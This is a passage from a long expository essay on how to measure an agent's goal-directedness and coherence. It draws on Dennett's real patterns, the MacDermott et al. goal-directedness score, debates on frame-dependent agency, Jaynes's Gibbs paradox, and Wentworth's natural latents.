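| 1% | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 |

At 25% noise the bars are still easy to see, but using them shortens an exact description of the frame by less than a fifth. An inexact description can be far shorter. "Bars with 25% noise" is only a few words, and anyone who redraws the frame as perfect bars gets three-quarters of the dots right.

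An observer therefore has to choose how much error to accept. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and is often wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his calculations take longer. If Jones is right 75% of the time and makes 100 one-dollar bets an hour at even odds, while Brown has time for only 20, Jones gains $50 an hour and Brown gains $18. Jones earns more with the less accurate pattern, but both patterns are real by Dennett's test because both beat chance.

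The test also rules out shortening descriptions just by inventing names. We could call the six frames A to F and send a single letter, but a general system needs a name for every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so the names would take 900 bits too. The same objection applies to the utility function that gives the top score to whatever a robot actually does, because writing it down requires writing down the robot's behavior. It also applies to coining one word for all the histories in which Blake behaves as he does, since someone has to explain what the word means.

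It doesn't distinguish green from grue, however, because "takes the green gem" and "takes the grue gem" are both far shorter than a list of a thousand choices. Both describe real patterns, one in Gwen's behavior and one in Blake's.

### A chess player made of squares

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to connect patterns of dots with beliefs. The game has a grid of square cells, each either on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on. If three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, so anyone who applies it correctly can predict every cell.

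A glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. An eater is a pattern that can destroy a glider and then repair itself. The cells themselves never move, but at the level of gliders, objects move, collide and disappear. We can predict a glider's path without calculating the state of any cell, as long as no debris gets in its way.

People have shown that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing one would cover about 10¹³ cells, which would need a screen three kilometers across if each cell were a millimeter wide. Such a machine could run a chess program and play against itself. Someone who knew this could ignore the cells and gliders, work out a good move for white, and predict that the pattern for that move will appear next.

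Dennett compares the effort of finding white's best move in your head with that of following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If there are 10¹³ cells and each move takes 200,000 steps, predicting a move from the physical stance takes 2 × 10¹⁸ cell updates. From the intentional stance, we need the position on the board, which takes about 240 bits to write down, since each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. We also have to compare perhaps 30 legal moves. Even if this takes a million small calculations, that is two trillion times fewer than the physical stance requires.

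Using the intentional stance means accepting errors that the physical stance would avoid. Dennett remarks that in chess the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, three remain, and a random guess among them is right a third of the time. Our prediction may also be wrong because the program plays badly or because debris breaks the machine.

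How much work the chess description saves depends on what we want to predict. It saves an enormous amount if we want the next move. If we want to know which cells will be on, we also need a scheme that links moves to patterns of cells, and even then we can predict only the cells that display the move.

This scheme is a coarse-graining, and it stays the same size however many games the machine in the Game of Life plays. We could also pair the successive states of a rock with the moves of a famous game, but the rock's states wouldn't help us find the next move. We would have to look up each move in a record of the game and add it to the scheme by hand, so the scheme would grow as fast as the game. This difference lets us say that the machine plays chess and the rock doesn't, without first assuming that either has goals.

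### Two good readings of one person

Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella, by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their readings mostly agree, but each treats as noise some behavior that the other explains. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. They also disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each is right some of the time, and neither can find a way to improve his reading by studying his mistakes. Dennett claims that in such a case no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes and wants.

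If she does kill herself, Brown wins this bet, but Dennett says Jones can dismiss the result as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about dinner. The evidence in the last seconds would favor Brown, but to use it, the two men would have to look at details they had both agreed to ignore. Dennett contrasts this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The two scales never disagree about how warm a room is, while Brown and Jones make different predictions.

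Dennett discusses two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, because they think it is computing different things. He holds that there is no answer to which machine it really is. If he is right, there may also be no answer to which of an agent's choices are incoherent, because an agent's errors are the choices that don't fit its goals.

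I doubt that Ella's case is quite as open as this. Suppose that Brown and Jones each make the same 100 predictions. Both are right about 80 and both are wrong about 8. They disagree about the other 12, and each is right about 6 of those, so each is right 86 times in total. Someone who used both readings would know more than either man, because the two are right 80 times out of 88 (91%) when they agree, and each is right only half the time when they disagree. In those cases, this observer would do best to say that Ella might do either. She may have no settled preference there, like the agent that can't compare pepperoni with anchovy. Dennett could answer that this is a third pattern, which takes more effort to use and leaves the first two as good as they were. But it does better in exactly the cases that seemed to have no answer, so we shouldn't conclude too quickly that nothing can improve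 on two rival readings.

We could also look inside the agent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behavior matches structures in the brain, much as we could find the rule for the bars by opening Dennett's program. This is a reasonable demand for a chess program, since its code might contain a table of scores for captured pieces. Dennett answers that order can appear without a matching rule inside. He makes another set of frames by scattering dots more densely in some places than in others, then repeatedly changing small groups of neighboring dots to their majority color. Fairly sharp bars appear, although no instruction specifies an edge.

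Critics have objected that this makes beliefs convenient fictions. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of what he saw as an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although we can't do without talking about them. If that is right, calling an agent coherent is also just a convenience.

In 1991 Dennett replied by comparing beliefs with centers of gravity. One critic objected that centers of gravity are obviously fictions, and another that they are obviously real. Dennett judges an abstract object by whether it helps us represent real forces and predict what will happen. The center of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost is as well defined as a center of gravity, but it fails this test. Beliefs pass it. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd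 in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this much better from what people will take the sign to mean than from its lettering. Astrologers also see patterns everywhere, but Dennett points out that people have become rich by selling these patterns and not by betting on them.

This is a good answer to the charge of fiction, but it leaves open which of many real patterns to use. James McAllister raised a similar question against two writers who thought that data contain many patterns and the world contains only a few phenomena. He asked how we could tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. Lewis would have looked for the most natural pattern. Dennett's bets suggest that we should look for the pattern that predicts best, which we can try to measure.

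### A score for a mouse that likes cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. A system is goal-directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior by supposing that it pursues that goal. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and goes one way. Suppose that it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. We find its score in four steps:

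1. We propose a goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. We work out what a mouse with this goal would do at each level of skill. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, we take the most random behavior that achieves it, so that we assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. The mouse then goes toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. If β is 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always goes for the cheese.
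3. We choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. This is β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8.
4. We compare the prediction with a coin toss. The average logarithm of the probability we gave to what the mouse did is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score measures evidence for the cheese hypothesis. Over 100 runs, the behavior of the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time would typically be more than 200 million times as probable under that hypothesis as under coin tosses.

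Doubling every utility leaves the score the same, as it should, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. The score is always 0 for a goal that the system can't affect, which matches our requirement that at least two of an agent's plans differ in expected utility. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function predicts it perfectly with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

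Often we don't know the goal. We can then name some target variables, consider every utility function over them, and keep the highest score. Now everything depends on which variables we name. We can work out the scores of four mice for three choices of target:

| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Where it ends up | Both where the cheese was and where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
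| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cheese seeker looks aimless if the target is where the mouse ends up, because it goes left and right equally often, while the mouse that always goes left looks aimless if the target is the cheese. These two mice are like Gwen and Blake. Both get the highest score in the third column, as would any mouse that always does the same thing in the same situation.

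The refinement lemma has a counterpart here. Any utility function over a coarse set of variables is also a utility function over a finer set, so adding variables can raise the score but never lower it. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the target. An agent that is goal-directed toward next week is therefore also goal-directed toward tomorrow.

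They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. For example, they say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces, since every deterministic policy gets the highest score for its own actions. Their measure avoids this trivial result by letting the observer leave the agent's actions out of the target, so the observer has to decide what to leave out. A low score may also only mean that we haven't thought of what the agent is after.

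Their experiments show a similar limit. They used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff, and widened the goal from one square to four. For the true reward, the score of the optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a bigger goal is easier to reach. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behavior, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest squares, so an observer who saw only its behavior would conclude that its goal was to reach just those squares, although it was optimal for the wider goal.

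The score depends on the kind of mistakes the observer expects as well as on the observer's choice of target variables. In another experiment, the agent chose a random action 10% of the time. Its score was only 2.4 for the environment's reward but 26.1 for the best utility function the search could find. This is probably because the measure assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and this agent was as likely to act randomly at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else.

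### Whether a frame makes the verdict arbitrary

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse. If there is no cheese in the corridor, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one that pursues cheese optimally. The same is true of a stone that can't move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

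These examples are a problem for a definition on which an agent has any goal that its behavior maximizes, but not for the 2024 score, which is 0 in all three cases if the target is the cheese or the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the missing cheese, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. This is true in the sense that none of them gives us any evidence of a goal. If the target also includes which way the mouse entered the black hole, a mouse that always enters from the left scores above 0. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly conclude from this that the answer depends on our ontology, but the two scores don't conflict, because they measure goal-directedness toward different targets.

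Their argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. We can add a condition to any goal we propose and get a different goal. We can rule out some of these by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece. But we can't try every condition, and the optimal agent on the grid shows that behavior in one setting, even when we know it perfectly, can fit a wide and a narrow goal equally well.

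They also consider two mice that react to each other's choices. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the 2024 method doesn't allow, and the methods that do allow loops quickly become too slow. This is a serious practical limit, but something can be hard to calculate, like tomorrow's weather, without being subjective.

They also don't expect to find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then trained two kinds of probe to tell from the weights which task each classifier had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They infer that goals have no unique signature in a network's weights, since many sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the failure of two kinds of probe on raw weights is weak evidence for such a general claim, and they acknowledge that the probes themselves may be at fault. Analyzing what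 a network does with its inputs might reveal goals that these probes missed.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more broadly that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it observes. A frame is a set of decisions about how to apply these four conditions. They argue that each condition depends on such a decision:

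- A boundary can go in several places. A person with a stick might include the stick or leave it out.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we use to describe it.
- Any system with outputs has some goal that fits them. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees might have exactly that as its goal.
- A rule that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive if we count any change in the response, and not adaptive if we count only changes in the rule.

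Abel and colleagues say they offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof for later. Each step of the argument shows that two plausible frames can give different verdicts. They conclude that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but that doesn't follow. For example, suppose the room needs heating on half of all days, and the working thermostat heats only on those days while the stuck one always heats. The thermostats get the same scores as the first two mice. The working thermostat scores 0.69 if the target is a comfortable room and 0 if it is the heater's setting, and the stuck one scores the reverse. Everyone who names the same target gets the same numbers, so the frame affects which fact we learn about the thermostat, but not whether that fact is true.

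Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depended on a frame, it would be a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. They propose to classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems have no memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems, the only ones that can be agents, change their own rules.

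Their classes also depend on a frame, in this case where we draw the system's boundary. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II. Suppose a thermostat turns the heat on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and otherwise leaves it as it was. If the boiler is part of the system, the system stores its last setting and belongs in Class II. If we draw the boundary around the switch alone and treat the boiler's state as an input, the switch has no memory.

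Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but we don't consider it arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train traveling at 30 meters per second moves at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Each speed is a fact about the passenger's motion relative to the train or the ground. Adding the train's speed to the first gives the second, and all observers moving at constant velocity agree on whether the passenger is accelerating.

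Goal-directedness shares some of these features. Once we fix the target and the theory of mistakes, the score is a fact about the system. But we can't convert a score for one target into a score for another. The cheese seeker and the random mouse both score 0 for where they end up, and we can't work out their scores for cheese from that. We have to go back to the behavior, from which we can calculate the score for any target. All observers can agree on the complete list of scores, just as they can agree on the motion of the passenger. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes a relation between a system and a way of modeling it, but so does a speed, and we can still measure speeds objectively.

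The laws of motion are equally simple for the passenger in the train and a person on the ground, so neither frame is better. But some target variables are better than others because they help us predict a system.

### Ranking frames by prediction

Abel and colleagues themselves suggest, following Dennett, that we might choose frames by their power to predict or explain. If we could do this without assuming what we want to find out, the choice would not be arbitrary. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the physical stance is always the most accurate and the finest set of target variables always gets the highest score. We also have to penalize long descriptions, as Dennett does with his frames. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative to their own approach.

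Suppose a mouse visits ten rooms with different wallpaper. The cheese is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the mouse always goes to it. Listing its ten moves takes ten bits. If the target is the cheese, one bit tells us whether the mouse seeks or avoids it, and all ten moves follow, so we save nine bits. If the target is the room together with the side the mouse chooses, we need a separate preference for each room, which takes ten bits and saves nothing. Both targets get the highest possible score for goal-directedness, but only the first shortens the description. If the mouse always goes left instead, the better target is the side it ends up on, which also saves nine bits. If it moves at random, usually no target saves anything. In each case we choose the target from the behavior, without assuming that the mouse has a goal.

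The number of bits in a description depends on the words we choose. Someone could invent a word for "left in the first, fourth and fifth rooms, and right in the others", and a mouse that followed this rule would seem to have a simple goal. But to translate between two languages, we need to define each new word only once, however often we use it. With enough rooms, a difference of a few bits in the definitions matters less than whether the predictions come true.

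By the end of 2031, Blake has taken blue gems for two years. Someone who describes gems by color can predict everything he does by giving him a utility function that favors green gems until the end of 2029 and blue gems after that. Speakers of either language will then agree that he is collecting grue gems. Before 2030, however, "he wants green" and "he wants grue" predict the same choices, so only length can separate them, and which is shorter depends on the language. Predictive gain can rank two frames only once they have made different predictions.

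The ranking also depends on what we want to predict and how much calculation we can do. The chess description is best for predicting the next move and nearly useless for predicting the state of a particular cell. The Martians would rank the physical stance first for both, since they can do unlimited calculation. But they would have to agree with us about how many errors each description makes and how much calculation it needs. So if an observer states a question and a limit on calculation, others can check their reasons for choosing a frame, just as they could check why a passenger who wants to know when they will reach the dining car measures speed relative to the train.

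Finally, a frame may predict well only because two variables have always gone together. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. As long as all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, "wants cheese" and "wants something yellow" predict equally well. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score covers only the situations in which we observe a system, and suggest that watching how it responds to deliberate changes might separate true goals from accidental ones. For example, we could put a yellow ball at one end of the corridor and white cheese at the other. If the mouse runs to the ball, "wants something yellow" predicts better in any vocabulary that distinguishes balls from cheese. But we would run this test only if someone had thought of yellow, and the mouse may be following a cue nobody considered, such as the smell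 of the glove used to place the ball.

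## A box of gas and the variables that survive at a distance

The experimenter in the corridor could misread the mouse because nobody had thought to record the smell of a glove. Physicists can also overlook a variable, and with a gas we can calculate the effect. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, E. T. Jaynes (1992) imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment we can do today. They differ only in that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an undiscovered element, and A1 doesn't.

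A partition divides a box into halves, with one mole of A1 on the left and one mole of A2 on the right, both at 300 K and the same pressure. Removing the partition lets the gases mix, but the temperature, pressure and total energy stay the same. A chemist today would say the argon's entropy hasn't changed, while a later chemist who had Whifnium would say it had risen, even if every atom had followed exactly the same path.

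Neither chemist is wrong. Entropy measures how many microstates (exact arrangements of all the atoms) fit a macrostate, and the two chemists use different macrostates. Today's chemist records only temperature, pressure, volume and the amount of argon, which are the same before and after. The later chemist also records where each kind of argon is, and far more arrangements fit "both kinds everywhere" than "A1 on the left, A2 on the right". For n moles of gas, half of each kind, mixing raises the entropy by nR ln 2, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. Multiplying by the temperature T gives the most work that we could have obtained from the mixing:

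W = 2RT ln 2 = 2 × 8.314 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3,460 joules

That is enough to lift a 70-kilogram person about five meters. To collect it, the later chemist makes the gases push pistons as they spread:

1. Put a piston made of Whifnium where the partition was. A2 passes through it, so only A1 pushes it along. As A1 slowly expands to fill the box, drawing in heat to stay at 300 K, it does RT ln 2, or 1,730 joules, of work. A2 has spread out without doing any.
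2. Add a piston made of Whafnium, another imaginary element, which lets A1 through and stops A2. Each gas now pushes its own piston, and together they do 3,460 joules of work.

Someone who removed the partition wasted 3,460 joules of work if they had the pistons available, but nothing if they could control only the temperature, pressure and volume. The amount wasted therefore depends on which variables a person can control. Jaynes adds that even after the discovery of Whifnium, a chemist can leave the pistons unused, ignore the difference between the two kinds of gas and still predict every measurement made without the pistons.

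Jaynes answers the objection that this makes entropy subjective by comparing it to fishing, where the number of fish you can catch is an objective fact even though it depends on what you know about fish. McGlynn (2025) recommends Jaynes's treatment to students and teachers as logically consistent.

### Hidden variables in gases and in agents

Jaynes describes how to trick someone who doesn't know that there are two kinds of argon, A1 and A2. To them, the box of argon looks the same after the pistons have done their work as it did before. But 3,460 joules of heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work, so total entropy seems to have fallen by 11.5 joules per kelvin, which the second law forbids. Jaynes advises anyone who sees this to look for the variable they missed. The chemist working the pistons could be tricked in the same way by someone who knows that A2 also comes in two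 kinds, and so on without end.

Similarly, an agent can be wasteful relative to one set of variables and not another. Suppose a cashier sells a rare ten-dollar note to a collector for ten dollars. If notes differ only in face value, she has made an even trade. Had she known about serial numbers, she could have asked for $50, so she has missed $40 relative to a description that includes them. Jaynes's advice also resembles the defense of Maurice, whose travel preferences look circular until we notice that he cares about cowardice.

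The parallel between the gas and an agent fails in two ways. First, a chemist who claims that there are two kinds of argon has to produce a piston that separates them, and anyone who uses it will get the same 3,460 joules, but we can excuse an agent's behavior by inventing a variable that nobody could test. Second, work is the agreed measure of loss in the gas, so we need to know only what the experimenter could control. To call an agent wasteful, we also need to know what it wants. Someone who has the pistons but needs mixed argon in the next ten seconds is not foolish to pull out the partition.

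Jaynes lets the experimenter choose any macroscopic variables that have reproducible connections with one another, like the equation that links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The position of a single atom has no such connection with anything we can measure. So the world limits the choice, and these limits might be narrow enough that very different observers would choose similar variables.

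### What reaches distant things

John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against it, describes it as the claim that some small summaries of the world capture the information that matters for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that most details of a system have no predictable effect on anything far away. We can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, and that speed affects the machine the gear drives. The random motion of one atom in the gear affects its neighbors for an instant and is then lost in the noise. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs is moving. Minds that need to predict distant things therefore have a reason to record the same few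 facts and ignore the rest.

Suppose a yes-or-no message passes down a line of people, each of whom gets it wrong 1% of the time. The first person's message carries one bit of information. The tenth listener receives 0.56 bits about the original, and the hundredth receives 0.013. A message will survive a very long line only if people pass it on with almost no mistakes.

Wentworth's telephone theorem generalizes this. Suppose each variable in a chain affects only the next, as the states of ever-wider regions might. The information that later variables carry about the first can't increase, because it has to pass through every variable in between. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and in that limit the remaining information passes from each variable to the next without loss. In a sealed, insulated box of gas, collisions soon make the positions of the atoms unpredictable,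 but the total energy and the number of atoms stay constant.

In 2023, critics who had worked through Wentworth's proofs pointed out that the theorem describes only the limit of infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so the variables we use every day belong to some intermediate distance, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't show that the amount of surviving information is small. Wentworth accepted both points and said that his earlier claim about small summaries had been too strong. Whether our universe has small summaries is an empirical question, and the success of thermodynamics is evidence that a gas has them.

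### Variables that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace infinite distance with two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature that explains the readings of two thermometers. A latent variable Λ is natural over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

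- **Mediation.** P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]. Once we know Λ, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. We can work out Λ from either part alone.

The conditions can also hold approximately. Approximate redundancy means that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are at most some small number ε, where H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after we observe X₁. Temperature is a natural latent over two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it very precisely from either region, and once we know it, we learn nothing about one region from the motion of the atoms in the other.

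Mediation and redundancy can conflict. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. She starts out considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she knew the bias, she would learn nothing about one batch from the other, so mediation holds exactly. But redundancy fails, because 1,000 flips of a roughly fair coin determine the bias only to within about 0.03. We can improve redundancy by rounding the bias to one of ten equal bands. Identifying the band takes 3.3 bits, and only about 0.3 bits of uncertainty remain after one batch. But rounding weakens mediation, because the bias can vary within a band. Even if Carol knows the band, one batch is evidence about where in it the bias lies, which helps her predict the other batch.

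If we keep only whether most flips came up heads, the two batches almost always give the same answer. The average uncertainty about one batch's answer after seeing the other is 0.058 bits. But this answer is far from a mediator, because a coin that usually lands heads might have a bias of 0.6 or 0.9.

Many pairs of things have no useful natural latent. For example, the heights of parents and children are related, but neither is enough to work out any fact about the family's height exactly. The two conditions also count against "grue", because both halves of a cut emerald show that the stone is green, but neither shows when someone first examined it.

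The main theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, whose models may contain different latent variables. It assumes that:

- they agree on how to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂;
- they assign the same probabilities to all combinations of X₁ and X₂;
- in each model, the latent variable is a mediator, so it fully explains how the two parts are related.

Alice doesn't know which latent variable Bob uses. She wants a guarantee that hers, Λ_A, is a function of his, Λ_B, whatever his turns out to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if Λ_A is natural. We can prove the exact version in two steps:

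1. Suppose that Λ_A is natural, so that it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Fix the value of Bob's variable. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary. Λ_A therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ_B.
2. Suppose that Alice has the guarantee. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once we know X₁, learning it again tells us nothing about X₂. So Λ_A must be a function of X₁. He might equally use X₂, so Λ_A must be a function of X₂ as well. This is redundancy, and we assumed mediation at the start.

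Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about a redundant variable, given a mediator, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the coin, the uncertainty about which side came up more often, given the bias, is at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The guarantee covers only the parts that Alice and Bob have agreed on. Suppose a box of argon contains an unknown proportion of A2, which is nearly the same in every spoonful. If X₁ and X₂ are the exact physical states of two spoonfuls, this proportion is part of the natural latent, along with the temperature, even if nobody has ever heard of A2. It isn't part of the latent if X₁ and X₂ are the readings of today's instruments, which don't depend on the proportion. Two chemists who agree on those readings will both have a variable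 that determines the temperature, but one may know about A2 while the other doesn't.

### Agents that act at a distance

Wentworth hopes to use variables like these to say which systems are coherent. A rock perfectly maximizes a utility function over its own behavior, but it leaves a messy room as it was, while a person often leaves the room tidier. Wentworth therefore looks for optimization at a distance. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes the systems of interest as those that robustly steer far-away parts of the world into a relatively small share of those parts' possible states.

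This helps us draw the boundary of an agent by deciding which of its physical effects count as actions. Your hair constantly collides with air molecules, and it would be odd to count each collision as an action. These collisions make almost no predictable difference to a party you are planning for next month, except through a few quantities such as the temperature of the room. If distant things depend only on a summary of what you do, we can define your actions as the contents of that summary.

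We can prove part of the link to coherence. Let X be the distant part of the world and S the summary through which everything the agent does affects X. Suppose the agent maximizes the expected value of u(X). Define v(S) as the average value of u(X) given S. Since X depends on the agent's behavior only through S, every plan has the same expected value under v as under u, so the agent also maximizes the expected value of v(S). If its plans don't all have the same expected value, the agent is coherent relative to S.

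This gives us a reason to merge outcomes that doesn't depend on the observer's tastes. Suppose the agent that pays to swap pizzas in a circle cares only about the world a year from now, and the trader keeps no records. The swaps then leave no trace except the missing cents. A utility function that gives two points for each swap isn't about anything that exists next year, so we can set it aside without calling it silly. If more money would also help the agent achieve its goals, the payments are a waste. But if the trader posts a list of the swaps online and people still read it next year, the swaps are part of S, and we can no longer set that utility function aside for this reason.

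The proof assumes that the agent cares only about X. If an agent is incoherent relative to S, it isn't maximizing anything about X alone. It might be confused, or it might care about something nearby, as a climber cares about how she reaches the summit. An agent can't act on a preference about details it has no way to affect, so we can safely ignore those. But it can affect many things around it that will never matter to anyone far away, and it could care about them.

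In his 2024 answer to the complaint that coherence theorems are empty, Wentworth gave his best guess at how a more general theorem would go:

1. Start with an agent that optimizes things far away in space and time. His toy theorem about final states already covers a simple case.
2. Show that steering those things into a small number of states is the same as maximizing a utility function over them. Wentworth has an argument for this, which gives every state a code that is shorter the higher its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average length of the code.
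3. Extend the toy theorem to space as well as time, and to agents that are uncertain about the world. He had not done this when he wrote the answer.

Wentworth has also proved that an agent's influence cannot grow with distance. Suppose a marble could be in any of 16 slots in a box, and you tilt the box so that it ends up in one of four. This halves the possibilities twice, which he counts as two bits of optimization. In a chain of causes, the number of bits applied to a later link is never greater than the number applied to an earlier one. A person who sends 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second to a computer game for an hour sends 36 million bits, so they can't bring about anything in the game that had less than one chance in 2^36,000,000 of happening with random inputs. A reader pointed out that the number of bits has no limit if we instead compare the player with someone who never touches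 the keyboard.

None of these results shows that an agent's goals are about natural latents. The theory also doesn't specify which natural latents count as resources, and Wentworth's plan to find resources in unfamiliar physics would need that. Temperature is a natural latent, but a higher temperature isn't better for most purposes. An agent could also want the temperature of a distant lake to be an even number of degrees, which is as strange as wanting to live an even number of weeks, even though temperature is a natural variable.

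### The parts have to come from somewhere

The critics of 2023 also objected that all of Wentworth's definitions start from a world already divided into parts. Their example has two particles, and we can make it more specific. Suppose the particles' positions on a line, X₁ and X₂, are either both near +5 or both near −5, with a little random variation in each. Then "which side they are on" is a natural latent, since either position reveals it and it accounts for the correlation between them. Physicists often describe such a pair by its center and the distance between the particles instead. We can infer the side from the center but not from the distance, and the center and distance are independent. Under this second description, only a constant is a natural latent, although both descriptions contain the same information.

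Wentworth replied that physics gives us a strongly preferred way to divide the world, because things mostly affect what is next to them. He argued that we can relabel the states within each small region without changing the shared information, and that there is no good reason to mix the states of several distant regions. A physicist who studies when quantum systems behave classically agreed that his field had reached a similar solution, and called location in space about as fundamental a constraint as physics offers. One of the critics doubted that this was enough, since a description by centers and distances mixes regions and still seems reasonable.

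Dividing a gas into parts by location works well, but it is less clear how location would apply to concepts like money or manners. A reader asked how the theory would account for the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three things, but we can't find "three" by examining the bottle alone. We could instead treat many groups of three things as the parts, but someone would first have to decide to group them that way.

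The critics also objected that, even if everyone agrees on the parts, the theorem guarantees only that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, not that anyone could calculate the function. With good public-key encryption, for example, the scrambled text and the public key may completely determine the message, but nobody without the private key can recover it in practice. Two minds could therefore share all their concepts in the theorem's sense and still be unable to understand each other.

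Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) replaces the single natural latent with a system of variables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points on a plane, which form two pairs of clusters. A good model has one variable for the shape that all the clusters share, one for the center of each pair, one for the center of each cluster, and some random variation for each point. To score a model, we choose any set of points, add up the entropy of every variable that helps to produce them, and compare the sum with the entropy of the points. The sum is never lower than the entropy of the points, and in a good condensation it is close to that entropy for every set.

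A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the complete list of 36 points but badly on the last point alone, because it needs the variables for all 36 to produce it. If two models both score perfectly on every set, their concepts match. For any group of observations, the variable in one model that explains what the group shares, together with the variables for all larger groups that include it, determines the corresponding variables in the other model. *Research directions in condensation* calls the more general version of this result, which allows for imperfect scores, the objectivity theorem. We can turn any natural latent into a simple condensation, so Wentworth and Lorell's result that natural latents determine each other is a special case.

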